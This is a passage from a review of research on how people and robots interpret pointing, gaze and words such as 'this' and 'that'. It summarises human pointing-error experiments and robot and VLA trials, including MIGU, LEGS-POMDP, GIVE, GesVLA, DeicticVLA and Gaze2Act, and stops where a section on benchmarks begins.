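They then installed the system on a wheeled humanoid robot and gave it eight tasks, three times each. Planning succeeded in 11 of the 24 trials (45.8%) with semantics alone, 10 (41.7%) with geometry alone, 20 (83.3%) with both, and 22 (91.7%) when the robot could also ask a question. Combining semantics and geometry produced nine more successes than semantics alone. Asking questions added two more, but both could come from the same task, so this is weak evidence of how much questions help in general. The results cover only planning and do not show how often the robot completed the movement.

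One task shows how the words and the image can help interpret "there". The robot was holding a cup, and the person pointed to where it should go. The geometry of the gesture gave substantial probability to the floor and to places near a trash can. The VLM favoured a table, and combining the two placed the target on the left side of the table. The same preference would make a mistake more likely if the person wanted the cup on the floor.

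### What the calculation takes for granted

Multiplying the two scores is correct only if the gesture and the words are independent once the target is fixed. For a given cup, knowing how someone describes it should not help predict how they point. Kranstedt and colleagues found that people used more words for objects farther away, where pointing was less precise. These trends don't necessarily violate independence, because distance is a property of the target and could explain both.

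The study by Whitney and colleagues is a better test, because all its participants chose among four objects on one table. Most requests were either completely ambiguous ("hand me that thing") or completely clear ("hand me the silver spoon"), and the people who spoke ambiguously also pointed. Someone who says only "that" is probably relying on the gesture and may point more carefully. If so, a better model would use a smaller σ for that person's gesture, but MIGU uses the same σ whatever the person says. LEGS-POMDP, by He and colleagues, makes the same assumption, and their paper lists it as a limitation.

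If the hand is visible in the image, the VLM's confidence could already reflect where the hand points, and the multiplication would count the gesture twice. The 46% accuracy without the geometry suggests that the VLM got little information from the hand, but a more capable model might get more.

Nobody has checked whether the VLM's confidences match how often it is right, for example whether candidates given 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. Lu and colleagues say that this would take a huge set of examples, and they treat the numbers as a rough ranking, but the calculation uses the exact values. In the example, cup A stays ahead as long as the VLM's confidence in B is below 78%. At 90%, B would win with a belief of 71%, so overconfidence about which cup is bigger could make the robot pass the wrong one. LEGS-POMDP has an adjustable weight for each source, so a designer could discount an overconfident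 VLM but would still have to find the right weight.

MIGU also assumes that people answer its questions correctly. But a person facing the robot across a table could misunderstand "Is it the one on the left?", because the robot's left is the person's right. If one answer in ten were wrong, asking about the two cups would add 29% of the value of success instead of 39%. The loss is modest, but MIGU treats the answer as certain and allows only one question, so it cannot detect a misunderstanding before it acts.

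Finally, the target has to be among the candidates. Step 5 makes the beliefs add up to one, so if the VLM misses cup A, A's share goes to the cups it did find. If it finds only cup B, the belief in B is 100% however far the ray passes from it, and the robot picks up B without asking. An extra candidate for "none of these" would hold some belief that the target isn't listed, and the robot could then look again when the gesture fits every listed object badly.

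## Experiments on people pointing for other people

In the cup example, the robot's choice depended heavily on σ, which is how far off people's pointing usually is. Psychologists have studied this error by having one person point at something while another guesses the target, usually with neither speaking. They found that observers make a consistent mistake, because people interpret pointing by a different rule from the one they use to point.

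### Why observers guess too high

In *Spatial (Mis-)Interpretation of Pointing Gestures to Distal Referents*, Herbort and Kunde (2015) tested 64 students as both pointers and observers. The students pointed at numbered squares on a pole 1, 2 or 3 m away while sensors tracked the eye, shoulder and fingertip. As observers, they looked at computer-generated side views of a man pointing at a similar pole and clicked on the spot they thought he meant.

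When the students pointed, they raised a fingertip until it lined up with the target in their own view. A line from the eye through the fingertip accounted for 98% of the variation in target height, against 55% for a line from the shoulder through the fingertip. When they judged where the man in the pictures was pointing, they extended the line of his arm instead. The arm line accounted for 91% of the variation in their guesses, and the eye line for 40%.

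An example shows why this makes observers guess too high. Suppose the pointer's eye is 25 cm above the shoulder, the fingertip is 70 cm in front of both, and the target is at shoulder height on a pole 2 m away. The line from the eye to the target falls 25 cm over 2 m. It has fallen about 9 cm when it reaches the fingertip, so the fingertip is about 16 cm above the shoulder. The arm therefore slopes upward even though the target is level with the shoulder. An observer who extends that slope to the pole guesses a point about 46 cm above the target.

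In general, the error is *h*(*D*/*f* − 1), where *h* is the height of the eye above the shoulder, *D* the distance to the pole and *f* the distance to the fingertip. The error doesn't depend on the target's height, but it grows quickly with the distance to the pole.

Observers don't extend the arm in a perfectly straight line, however. The farther away the pole is, the more their guesses drift toward the height of the pointer's shoulder. Herbort and Kunde model this as a weighted average of the straight extension and an expectation that targets lie around shoulder height. The expectation had a weight of about 6% at 1 m and 35% at 3 m, and their formula implies about 20% at 2 m. For the target in the example, the predicted errors are:

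| Distance to the pole | Extending the arm in a straight line | With the drift toward shoulder height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 11 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 m | 46 cm | 37 cm |
| 3 m | 82 cm | 53 cm |

Real errors seem to be smaller. In a later experiment by Herbort and Kunde, eleven pairs of people without special instructions had an average error of about 21 cm over the same three distances. One reason may be that people often hold the finger slightly below the line from eye to target. In the example, lowering the fingertip by 3 cm would reduce the straight-line error at 2 m by almost 9 cm.

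Observers also made almost no use of the pointing man's head, although six other students could tell roughly where he was looking from the head alone. Tilting his arm by 10° moved the original students' guesses by 27 cm at 2 m, while tilting his head by 10° moved them by 0.1 cm. Another six students saw only the arm, and their guesses differed from the original ones by 3 cm on average.

The mismatch seems to come more from where people stand than from whether they are pointing or interpreting. Herbort, Krause and Kunde (2020), in *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*, had 24 women do both in virtual reality. They saw the scene through the pointer's eyes in half of the trials and from 3.5 m to the pointer's right in the other half. Through the pointer's eyes, they lined up the fingertip with the target in both roles. From the side, they roughly followed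 the line of the arm in both roles when judging height, but neither this line nor the one from the pointer's eye through the fingertip predicted their sideways judgements well.

A robot with a depth camera can calculate the line from eye to fingertip wherever it stands, so it doesn't have to repeat human observers' mistake of guessing too high. Its accuracy is limited by how consistently people point, not by how well human observers guess. Herbort and Kunde recommend that gesture-recognition systems model how people point, and that artificial characters that point for people model how people interpret pointing. A robot trained on observers' guesses instead of pointers' actual targets would probably learn to aim too high.

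### Telling people about the mistake

Telling observers to follow the line from the pointer's eye through the fingertip, and to ignore the arm, reduced their error by only about 25% in *How to point and to interpret pointing gestures* (Herbort and Kunde, 2016). The study compared three groups of 12 pairs. In each pair, one person pointed at numbers on a vertical scale 1, 2 or 3 m away, and an observer standing 2 m to the side wrote down a guess. The observers in one group received the instruction, along with a diagram.

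Some observers may not have followed the instruction. When the experimenters later asked the 12 observers how they had done the task, only seven mentioned the eye-to-finger line. Those seven guessed 11.6 cm too high on average, and the other five 20.6 cm too high, about the same as people who had received no instruction. This split is only suggestive with so few people. But even the seven guessed too high, and Herbort and Kunde think an outstretched arm is hard to ignore.

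Changing how people point also helped somewhat. In another of the three groups, the pointers rested their heads on their right shoulders and looked through the right eye, which brings the eye line closer to the arm line. Their observers made smaller errors at 2 and 3 m, but not at 1 m. In a second experiment with 18 pairs, pointers looked at the target, closed their eyes and then pointed. Closing their eyes cut the error nearly in half, probably because they could no longer steer the fingertip into their line of sight. Imagining a stick that extended the arm to the target made no reliable difference.

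None of these instructions removed the error, so telling users in a robot's manual how to point probably won't help much. Few users would also want to rest their heads on their shoulders while giving orders.

### Accuracy, distance and crowding

Bangerter and Oppenheimer (2006), in *Accuracy in Detecting Referents of Pointing Gestures Unaccompanied by Language*, found much smaller errors. They seated pairs of students side by side, with their chair backs 168 cm from a wall showing a line of 70 numbered boxes. One student pointed at a box and the other wrote down its number. With six pairs and a horizontal line, guesses were off by 3.5° on average, toward the pointer's side. With six other pairs and a vertical line, guesses were 2.5° (about 6 cm) too high. In a third experiment, an experimenter did all the pointing, and the 11 participants whose data were included were off by 2.5° horizontally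 and 1.8° vertically. Hiding the pointer's body and upper arm behind a board did not make the participants less accurate.

At 2 m, a 3° error is about 10 cm. A single guess could easily miss by more, because these figures are averages in which errors to the left cancel errors to the right.

The seating may explain some of the difference from Herbort and Kunde's results. Krause and Herbort (2024), in *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space*, describe observers as combining two cues, the direction of the arm and whatever they see behind the fingertip. The second cue has more influence when the observer is close to the pointer, as Bangerter and Oppenheimer's students were. However, when Herbort and Kunde showed six people the same gestures from the side and from over the pointer's shoulder, the guesses from over the shoulder were only about 3 cm lower.

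An earlier experiment by Butterworth and Itakura suggested that observers need about 15° between neighbouring targets, or more than half a metre at a distance of 2 m. They used only six targets, and Bangerter and Oppenheimer argue that this distorted the result. A target at the end of a short row has only one neighbour that observers could mistake it for, so even guesses are more accurate at the ends.

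The table experiment by Kranstedt and colleagues is closer to the robot's situation, because the listener stood at the opposite end of the table from the person pointing. The 32 toy airplane parts lay in eight rows 20 cm apart. In 23 sessions the pointer could not speak, and the listener picked the part they thought the pointer meant. The results table shows how often the listener chose the wrong part, out of at most 96 attempts in each row.

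| Row, counting from the pointer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 42 | 44 | 33 |

Pointing alone worked perfectly in the nearest rows and failed almost half the time in the sixth and seventh. When the pointers could also speak, there were hardly any failures in any row. Kranstedt and colleagues think pointing alone worked better in the last row because people deliberately aimed past the far edge of the table, and listeners understood this to mean "the ones at the very back". A robot that took the gesture literally would find no object where the person was pointing.

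Pointing also needs to be more accurate when the speaker means a place rather than an object. *That and There* collected over 7,000 judgements from online workers who watched animations of a robot arm giving pick-and-place instructions. The workers usually identified the right object even when the arm pointed imprecisely, but they needed much more careful pointing to identify a place. They could pick an object in roughly the right direction, but an empty tray has nothing on it to guide the guess. The same reasoning should apply when the roles are reversed and a robot has to work out which place a person means.

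### Pointing less and saying more

People usually avoid these failures by describing the target. In *Using Pointing and Describing to Achieve Joint Focus of Attention in Dialogue* (2004), Bangerter had pairs of people talk and gesture to identify targets in displays that both could see. The displays were at arm's length or 25, 50, 75 or 100 cm beyond it, and only some of the pairs could point. The closer the display, the more people relied on pointing and the less they said. Pointing mainly replaced descriptions of where the target was, such as "in the top left". This suggests that people point to direct the listener to a region, then use words to pick out the target within it.

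Speakers seem to know fairly well when a gesture won't be enough. In Kranstedt and colleagues' table experiment, the people pointing began using more words at around the fifth row, where silent pointing started to fail often. They also mentioned more kinds of feature, such as colour or shape, averaging about one for the nearest row and nearly two for the farthest.

People may even be too cautious when they point. In *Do pointers' choices of finger-referent distances reflect their representations of pointing accuracy*, Herbort and Krause asked people to walk toward a made-up map and point at one of its cities. The closer together the cities were, the closer people walked before pointing, as they would if they imagined a cone extending from the finger. But they went much closer than such a cone required. Bangerter and Oppenheimer suggest that people don't rely on pointing to the limit of its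 accuracy because clearing up a misunderstanding takes effort.

This gives some support for a robot using a smaller σ when someone says only "that", and suggests using a larger σ when they add a long description.

### Pointing in a household task

Pointing in the laboratory is more controlled than pointing at home. In most of these experiments, the pointer stood or sat still, aimed at one marked spot, and held the arm out until the observer had answered. Many also varied only the target's height or only its sideways position, so they missed how the two affect each other. Krause and Herbort found this interaction when they showed 23 people in virtual reality a figure pointing at a wall. How high people judged the target to be depended partly on how far the arm pointed to the side.

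In *An Empirical Study on Pointing Gestures Used in Communication in Household Settings* (Kukier et al., 2025), 34 people instructed a human assistant at a table of kitchen objects. The participants taught the assistant names, colours and shapes, then had the assistant fill a bowl with fruit, using requests like "Put this round object in this concave object". They stood about 50 cm from the table and were not allowed to touch anything. The researchers coded 476 videos of 15 of the participants by hand.

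Participants pointed with one hand in 94% of the videos, and their gaze accompanied a gesture in 98%. When they pointed at a single object, they used the index finger 54% of the time and the whole hand 46%. Individuals were fairly consistent, with nine of the 15 mostly using the finger and six mostly using the whole hand. The number of gestures per person ranged from 40 to 312.

The whole-hand gestures are awkward for systems such as MIGU, which calculates a ray only when the index finger is fairly straight. An open hand might meet that condition, though a loose wave might not. Since each person kept to one style, a household robot could learn how its owner points, as Kukier and colleagues recommend.

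The researchers did not report how accurately people pointed or how often the assistant misunderstood. They recorded the speech but did not analyse it, so the study can't show how much the words helped. All the participants were native Polish speakers using English, which may have changed how they gestured. The instructions also asked them to point, and the gestures of people who have not been asked to point may be even harder to interpret. *Pointing to Visible and Invisible Targets* describes gestures by people who had stopped briefly on their way somewhere. Observers agreed well on most aspects of these gestures, but not on which way the palm faced, because the hand kept moving.

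### When people look, point and speak

A robot also has to decide which moment of the gesture to measure. People usually look at a thing before they mention it. Griffin and Bock tracked the eyes of people describing pictures and reported in 2000 that speakers began looking at each thing less than a second before naming it.

Pointing also tends to start before the word, but by less. Cheung, Hartley and Monaghan (2024), in *Better early than late*, cite an analysis by Donnellan and colleagues of a large set of recorded utterances, in which pointing gestures began about 370 milliseconds before the word for the object. But a gesture is most informative some time after it starts. Deichler, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Context-Aware Human-like Pointing Gestures with RL Motion Imitation*, recorded an actor pointing at 83 target positions and found that raising the arm took 0.7 seconds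 on average. If both figures held for the same person, the arm would reach its final position about a third of a second after the word began.

Bolt's rule of reading the coordinates when the user says "there" can fail with a robot, because the user has no white "x" to wait for and may start the word while the arm is still rising. A robot would do better to look for the moment, within a second or so of the word, when the hand is steadiest.

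On a screen, the gap between pointing and speaking can be longer. In the 1990s, Sharon Oviatt and her colleagues studied people who used speech and a pen with a computer map. They found that people often finished with the pen before they started to speak. A program that only accepts gestures made while the person says the matching word would miss many of these gestures.

People can judge quite accurately where someone is looking. Bangerter and Oppenheimer cite an experiment by Gale and Monk in which observers' average error was 3.8° horizontally and 2.6° vertically, about the same as Bangerter and Oppenheimer found for pointing. The eyes also reach a target before the hand does, but a person may look at things other than the target. Someone choosing between two cups will probably look at both before asking for one, and may look at the tray, their own hand or the listener while speaking. Some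 of Kukier and colleagues' participants looked at the assistant while they pointed at an object. Raising an arm takes more effort than moving the eyes, and people seldom do it by accident.

Across three experiments, *Pointing over gaze* (2026) found that a picture of a pointing hand directed people's attention more robustly than a picture of someone's gaze. This advantage did not depend on the hand being closer to the target or more eye-catching. The experiments tested what attracts an observer's attention, so they are only indirect evidence about which cue better reveals what a speaker means.

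### What "this" and "that" reveal

The choice of word can also provide a clue. In the traditional account, "this" refers to things near the speaker and "that" to things farther away. Experiments by Kenny Coventry and colleagues suggest that the boundary is related to reach. English and Spanish speakers who named objects at different distances along a table used "this", or its Spanish equivalent, more often for objects they could reach. When they pointed with a stick, they used it for objects farther away.

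The boundary is gradual, however, and can also depend on where the listener is. Researchers have reported that when two Spanish speakers face each other, they treat everything between them as near, whichever of them is closer to it. In some languages, the choice of word also depends on the listener's attention. Turkish has a separate word, "şu", that speakers use mainly for something the listener has not yet noticed.

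Languages with three such words divide the space in different ways. In some, the middle word refers to things at a medium distance from the speaker. In others, it refers to things near the listener. Japanese, for example, uses "kore" for things near the speaker, "sore" for things near the listener, and "are" for things far from both. Linguists disagree about which description fits Spanish "ese", the middle word between "este" and "aquel".

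If the two cups are side by side, none of this helps the robot choose between them. If one cup is within the person's reach and the other is next to the robot, an English speaker's "that" slightly favours the one next to the robot. Japanese "sore" would favour it more strongly, provided the robot's language model treats the robot as the listener when judging what is near whom.

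## Trials of robots that follow pointing and gaze

In *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Noora Sassali and Roel Pieters measured how accurately a camera system could locate the spot a person pointed at on a 60 by 80 cm work surface. They then tried the same method in complete sorting tasks.

In Sassali and Pieters's trial, software finds the person's shoulder and wrist in a depth camera's image, extends the line between them until it meets the tabletop, and averages the last five results to steady them. The tester pointed at ten marked targets. On average, the calculated point was 3.0 to 3.3 cm from the target with the right hand and 6.4 to 6.7 cm with the left. The size of the error varied by only about half a centimetre, so much of it was probably a consistent bias, which Sassali and Pieters think calibration could reduce. The errors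 were largest at the far side of the table, where the line tended to overshoot.

One right-handed person did all the tests, so the figures reflect how that person points as much as how well the software works. They also can't show whether a left-handed person would get the opposite pattern.

### From a point on the table to a sorted bolt

To choose an object, the system takes 15 readings and accepts them only if they stay within 5 cm of their average. It then picks the object nearest to that average. The choice is still correct if the error is less than half the distance to the next object. Objects must therefore be at least 6 cm apart for an error of 3 cm, and at least 13 cm apart for an error of 6.5 cm.

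A test with four bolts at the corners of a square roughly confirmed this. When the bolts were 20 cm apart or more, the system always chose correctly. At 6, 8 and 10 cm, it made no mistakes with the right hand on the two bolts that Sassali and Pieters consider the fairest test of that hand. At 4 and 2 cm, it missed one of these two every time. Results with the left hand were good at 10 cm and much worse at smaller spacings.

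The other bolts made the system look more accurate than it was. With the left hand, it picked two of them correctly even at 2 cm, because the overshoot happened to go in their direction and no other bolts lay beyond them. A point that landed well past one of these bolts was still closest to it. Targets at the end of a row have the same advantage in experiments with human observers.

Places were harder to identify. The system always identified square areas 20 cm wide, but with 10 cm squares it was right 73% of the time for the right hand and 57% for the left, and with 5 cm squares only 21% and 8%. The experimenters had also defined the areas in advance, whereas an empty tray would normally have no predefined areas.

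Sassali and Pieters then connected the system to a robot arm and had the tester sort four big and four small bolts, about 10 cm apart, into two areas. In one version, the tester chose each bolt only by pointing. In the other, the tester first said "big bolt" or "small bolt", which limited the choice to bolts of that size. Speech helped more with the left hand, where pointing alone was less accurate. It raised the share of correct picks from 43.8% to 68.8% with the left hand and from 81.3% to 84.4% with the right. If each figure comes from 32 picks, as the percentages suggest, that is eight more correct picks with the left hand and one more with the right.

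These figures measure the whole system, including parts that have nothing to do with pointing. The object detector often confused the bolts, and the testers had to adjust the setup between attempts. The task also became easier as the robot removed bolts, because there were fewer left to choose from.

### What earlier robots could do

The system has no way to recognise when a gesture begins. It calculates a point whenever it can see a shoulder and a wrist, and relies on the readings staying steady. Nickel and Stiefelhagen had dealt with this problem in the 2000s. Besides comparing body lines, they trained a program to recognise the beginning, hold and end of a gesture from hand movements. Adding head direction helped it miss fewer gestures and raise fewer false alarms. People usually face what they are pointing at, so head direction helps detect a gesture even though it is too coarse to pick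 out one of two cups.

Later work relaxed other restrictions. In 2014 Cynthia Matuszek and colleagues trained a model on people's unscripted gestures and descriptions. Whitney and colleagues' program, which made 14 updates a second, followed in 2016. GIRAF (2023), by Li-Heng Lin and colleagues, used large pretrained models to interpret gestures in context. It turned the gesture into text, which a language model used to plan the robot's actions. A description such as "the person is pointing to the left" is easy for a language model to use, but it may be too coarse to distinguish two neighbouring cups a few degrees apart.

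### Searching for something out of sight

All these systems work best when the target is in front of the camera. He and colleagues designed LEGS-POMDP for a robot that may have to go and look for it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a way of planning when the robot can't observe everything that matters. Here the robot has a map of the obstacles but doesn't know where on the map the target is. Its belief gives each location a probability, and it works roughly as follows:

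1. The person points and says what they want. The gesture raises the probability of locations near the pointing direction, and the words raise the probability of locations where something fits the description.
2. The planner simulates many possible sequences of moves and looks, starting from the current belief, and chooses the action that leads to the best results on average. Each move or look has a small cost, and correctly declaring that it has found the target earns a large reward.
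3. The robot carries out the action. If it looked, it updates the belief with what the camera saw, giving most weight to objects near the centre of the view and at a favourable distance.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it declares that it has found the target.

For example, suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability to a cup being on the counter, 30% to a shelf and 20% to a side table. The robot looks at the counter and sees no cup. If its camera detects a cup there nine times out of ten when one is present, the probability for the counter falls to 9%, and the probabilities for the shelf and side table rise to 55% and 36%. The robot should probably try the shelf next, unless the side table is much closer.

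The pointing direction is the average of three lines, which run from the eye, the shoulder and the elbow to the wrist. Words that fit a location badly never reduce its probability to zero, so the robot may still recover when the speech recogniser mishears or the person says "mug" for something the software calls a cup.

He and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds of up to 20 by 20 cells, with other objects to mislead the robot.

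| Instruction | Found the target | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 162 |
| Gesture only | 62% | 123 |
| Words only | 71% | 96 |
| Gesture and words | 89% | 77 |
| Misleading gesture | 17% | 91 |
| Misleading words | 9% | 96 |
| Gesture and words that conflict | 2% | 59 |

The robot did much worse with misleading instructions than with none. Without an instruction, it searched for a long time and found the target about half the time. With conflicting instructions, it usually stopped early at the wrong object. It can't ask the person about the conflict because it can only move, look and declare that it has found the target.

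The simulation probably overstates how useful correct instructions would be in a home, because the program supplied the gestures as ready-made observations instead of reading them from people's arms. Results also depend heavily on the setting. In another set of simulations, the same planner found the target 96% of the time without any instruction.

He and colleagues also ran the system on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, but they give no success rate for its searches. They measured how quickly the belief narrowed in a scene with five objects, three of them identical red cups, when the robot could look but not move. They used entropy, which falls as the belief concentrates on fewer locations. After ten looks, entropy had fallen by 61% with gesture and words, 41% with gesture alone and 34% with words alone. The gesture contributes more here because describing a red cup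 doesn't distinguish between the three. But entropy measures only how certain the robot is, and a misleading gesture could also make it more certain.

### Giving a gesture to a VLA

LEGS-POMDP keeps its belief state separate from its movements. A designer using a vision-language-action model (VLA) has to include the gesture in the images or the instruction, or add another input.

*GIVE* draws the index-finger ray and the skeleton of the hand on the robot's camera image. After the hand has been still for a second, a VLM writes a short description of the gesture and what the robot should do. The description uses "the target object" instead of a name, because a wrong name would mislead the robot and even a correct one wouldn't distinguish two identical objects.

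In the trials, a person pointed at a peach, a mango or a carrot. The robot had to pick it up, wait until the person held out an open palm, and hand it over. The baseline was π0.5, an existing VLA, without the drawings or descriptions. Each version had 30 attempts.

| Version | Moved toward the right object | Picked it up | Handed it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 46.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| With the hand's skeleton | 56.7% | 30.0% | 3.3% |
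| With the skeleton and the line | 70.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| With the skeleton, the line and the description | 86.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The description made the largest difference to the handover, because it specified whether the robot should wait or deliver. It is less clear why it would help the robot find the right object, since it doesn't identify that object. The gain from 70.0% to 86.7% is five more successful attempts out of 30 and could partly be chance.

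A separate test supports drawing the line. The researchers showed a VLM the scene and asked which object the person meant. It was right in 40% of 20 trials with the plain image, little better than guessing among three objects, and in 90% with the drawings. It recognised the type of gesture about equally well either way, so the drawings mainly helped it work out where the person was pointing.

GIVE also moved toward the right object in eight of ten attempts with one person it had not seen in training, and in six of ten with another. It is slow, because the hand has to stay still for one second at the start of each phase and the VLM then takes almost five more seconds to write its description.

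*GesVLA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the gesture as a separate input. The system picks out the video frames in which the hand pauses and measures the positions of the wrist and three joints of the index finger. A VLM uses these measurements, the frames and the sentence to work out which spots the person pointed at. A second VLM monitors the scene while the robot moves. It receives the spots as marks on the image and can also use the first model's internal calculations, which may contain details that the marks leave out.

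Few recordings of people pointing come with exact targets, so Guo and colleagues made their own. They took 300 photographs of real tables, chose targets in them, and drew computer-generated hands moving from one target to the next, which gave them about 16,000 training examples. They shifted each target slightly at random to imitate imprecise pointing. Without these shifts, accuracy on real gestures fell from 94% to 42%.

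In that test, an experimenter pointed at a block and a plate and said "Pick this up and put it there" in 88 new scenes, each with at least seven objects. An answer had to identify both the block and the plate correctly to count. GesVLA's first VLM got 83 of the 88 right. A general-purpose VLM, Qwen3.5-plus, got 34, often because it chose the object nearest the fingertip instead of following the finger's direction. A program that calculated a ray from the index finger and chose the object closest to that ray got 52.

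Requests with two targets, such as "put that there", are harder than finding a single target because the program has to get both right. The ray program found 78% of the individual targets. If its errors were independent, it would find both targets in about 61% of requests (0.78 × 0.78), and it actually found both in 59%.

The ray program may be a weak baseline. It estimated depth from an ordinary image, and Guo and colleagues found that a mistake in any of its parts could make it fail. *Pointing-Guided Target Estimation via Transformer-Based Attention* (Müller, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for a simpler method, tested on recordings of 18 people pointing at objects on a robot's table. Extending a two-dimensional line through the wrist and index finger identified the right object 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a trained model. But over a third of the samples showed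 hands at rest, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Guo and colleagues.

Guo and colleagues then had a robot arm carry out three tasks, each 20 times. It moved blocks onto plates, selected cups of jelly, and picked peppers and bananas out of bins.

| Version | Blocks | Jelly | Fruit and vegetables | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA with a written description, no gesture | 45% | 35% | 15% | 31.7% |
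| VLA with targets from the general-purpose VLM | 50% | 30% | 15% | 31.7% |
| VLA with targets from the ray program | 55% | 30% | 40% | 41.7% |
| GesVLA with marks on the image only | 70% | 55% | 60% | 61.7% |
| Full GesVLA | 95% | 75% | 80% | 83.3% |

Reading the first model's internal calculations gave results more than 20 percentage points better than the marks alone. GesVLA's approach therefore seems better than marking the image, but Guo and colleagues did not test it against GIVE's drawings, and the two teams used different robots and tasks.

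### Clicking instead of pointing

In *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), the user taps the target on a tablet showing the robot's camera view, so the system doesn't have to measure an arm. Image-segmentation software outlines the tapped object and follows it as it moves. The VLA receives the outlined region, called a mask, along with a sentence such as "pick up this block". The user can also give only the tap or only the sentence.

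This resembles pointing at Bolt's screen more than pointing across a table, and few people would carry a tablet to ask for a cup. But the experiment is useful because it shows how often a VLA fails even when it has precise information about the target.

The robot picked up blocks, put a block into one of several identical bowls, and put stuffed toys into baskets. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the VLA on language alone.

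| Task | Trials | Language-only VLA | DeicticVLA, words only | DeicticVLA, words and tap | DeicticVLA, tap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a block, familiar wording | 24 | 70.8% | 29.2% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Pick a block, new colours or positions | 16 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| Choose a bowl, familiar wording | 15 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Choose a bowl, new positions | 20 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
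| Sort toys, familiar toys | 40 | 67.5% | 62.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Sort toys, new kinds of toy | 12 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |

Tapping helped most when the words were unfamiliar. A robot that has never learned "fifth from the left" or "monkey" can still pick up whatever the user taps. With familiar wording, the language-only VLA outperformed every version of DeicticVLA on blocks and bowls. Training one model to accept both words and taps also made it worse at following words alone, at least with so few demonstrations.

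Tapping worked least well with the familiar blocks. The robot failed about half the time even though the user had tapped the right block, often because it grasped a block that looked large in its wrist camera. A better estimate of where people point would not fix these failures.

### Following the eyes

In *Gaze2Act*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a humanoid robot could follow gaze without any pointing. The user wears eye-tracking glasses, looks at the target and says a keyword. The software then records where the user is looking and outlines the object at that point. The keyword serves the same purpose as "there" in Bolt's system, and it lets the user look away while the robot works.

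The user's glasses and the robot view the scene from different positions, so the system has to find the same object in both views. It compares the outlined object's appearance with that of each object the robot can see and picks the closest match. It then outlines the match on the robot's image and gives the VLA a summary of the object's position and appearance.

Across 15 tasks with 50 trials each, the gaze system succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the best of three systems that relied on verbal descriptions. On the ten tasks with whole objects, the gaze system chose the right target in 93% of trials and the best of the others in 68%. The advantage was large for transparent bottles, which software that searches for an object by its description often failed to find.

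Users could also indicate part of an object by looking at it, which is seldom clear when they point from a distance. When the user looked at the handle, head or neck of a hammer, or at different parts of a cup, the robot aimed for the right part in about 80% of trials. When the target changed after the robot had started moving, the gaze-guided robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with four and five for the two description-based systems in that test.

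The trials do not show how well the method would distinguish two identical cups. Matching by appearance should have trouble with them, because they look the same from either position. At least some of the objects in the trials differed visibly, since in the example Zuo and colleagues give, the description-based systems could ask for "the red patterned cup with white lid". A pointing ray can distinguish identical objects if they are far enough apart. Zuo and colleagues did not test pointing on the same tasks, so which signal works better could depend on the scene.

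People who cannot easily raise an arm may have to use gaze instead of pointing. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines eye tracking with a VLM for such users. The VLM infers from the user's gaze what they want done, and the robot then does it on its own.

Some robots learn from gaze during training but don't follow it in use. *GazeAct* (2026) recorded where operators looked on the camera feed while they controlled a robot by hand, over 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, and used the recordings to train a vision-language-action model (VLA) to attend to the right parts of an image. The finished robot needs no eye tracker. The training may help it find an object that the words describe, but gives it no information about what a particular user means by "this".

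### Where robots go wrong

A robot can fail because it misreads the person's body, extends the wrong line from it, has too many candidates close together, matches a gesture with the wrong word, or can't see the target. The trials measured some of these failures much better than others.

Sensing errors are common but hard to count. In Sassali and Pieters's tests, the software sometimes misplaced the resting right wrist when the left arm crossed in front of it, and then registered a gesture by a hand that wasn't pointing. GIVE depends on finding the hand's joints, which is difficult when the hand is blurred or partly hidden. Its line is also two-dimensional, and when the hand is far from the table, the line can pass between two objects without showing which is meant. None of these trials reports how many failures came from sensing alone. The closest figure is from a test on recorded images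 by He and colleagues, whose software detected the person in 92.6% of cases.

The same recordings show most clearly how the choice of body line affects error. The line from shoulder to wrist was off by 17.0° on average, elbow to wrist by 20.2°, and eye to wrist by 24.4°. Averaging several lines reduced the error to 14.4°. The best line also changed with the target. The elbow line was often the most accurate for low objects but overshot high ones, so a robot that always uses one line will do worse on some shelves than on others. In live use, Sassali and Pieters also found the shoulder line clearly better than the elbow line for their table.

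Two trials varied how crowded the objects were. Sassali and Pieters moved the bolts closer together, and Guo and colleagues changed the number of blocks on the table. With fewer than five blocks, the VLA that used the ray program succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with four of ten with five or more. The full GesVLA dropped from ten successes to nine, and the version that passed on only marks dropped from ten to four. A single mark on the image may therefore not be precise enough when the objects are close together.

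No trial measured wrong pairing on its own. Some of Guo and colleagues' tasks required the robot to take several objects in the order in which the person had pointed. With jelly cups, GesVLA succeeded in nine of ten attempts with one cup and six of ten with several, but both missed grasps and wrong orders counted as failures. When a user taps a toy and then a basket, the real-robot version of DeicticVLA merges both into one mask that doesn't record which tap came first, so the model has to work out the pairing. The robot can still tell a toy from a basket, but if the user wanted one cup stacked inside another, the mask would not show which cup to pick up.

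He and colleagues tested targets that were out of view, but reported success rates only for simulations. The other robots are designed for targets that are in the image, so when the target isn't there, they are likely to choose something else.

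## Tests of AI models on recorded pointing

A robot trial needs a robot and a person to point at things for it, so many trials have only a few dozen attempts. A benchmark uses recordings instead, so researchers can run any model on thousands of items. Each item has an image or video of someone pointing, a question or command, and the correct answer.

Someone has to decide what the person in each recording was pointing at before that can be stored as the correct answer. Researchers have asked the person, worked out the target from the direction of the finger, or scripted the target beforehand, and the method they choose affects what a high score means.

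### Boxes around objects

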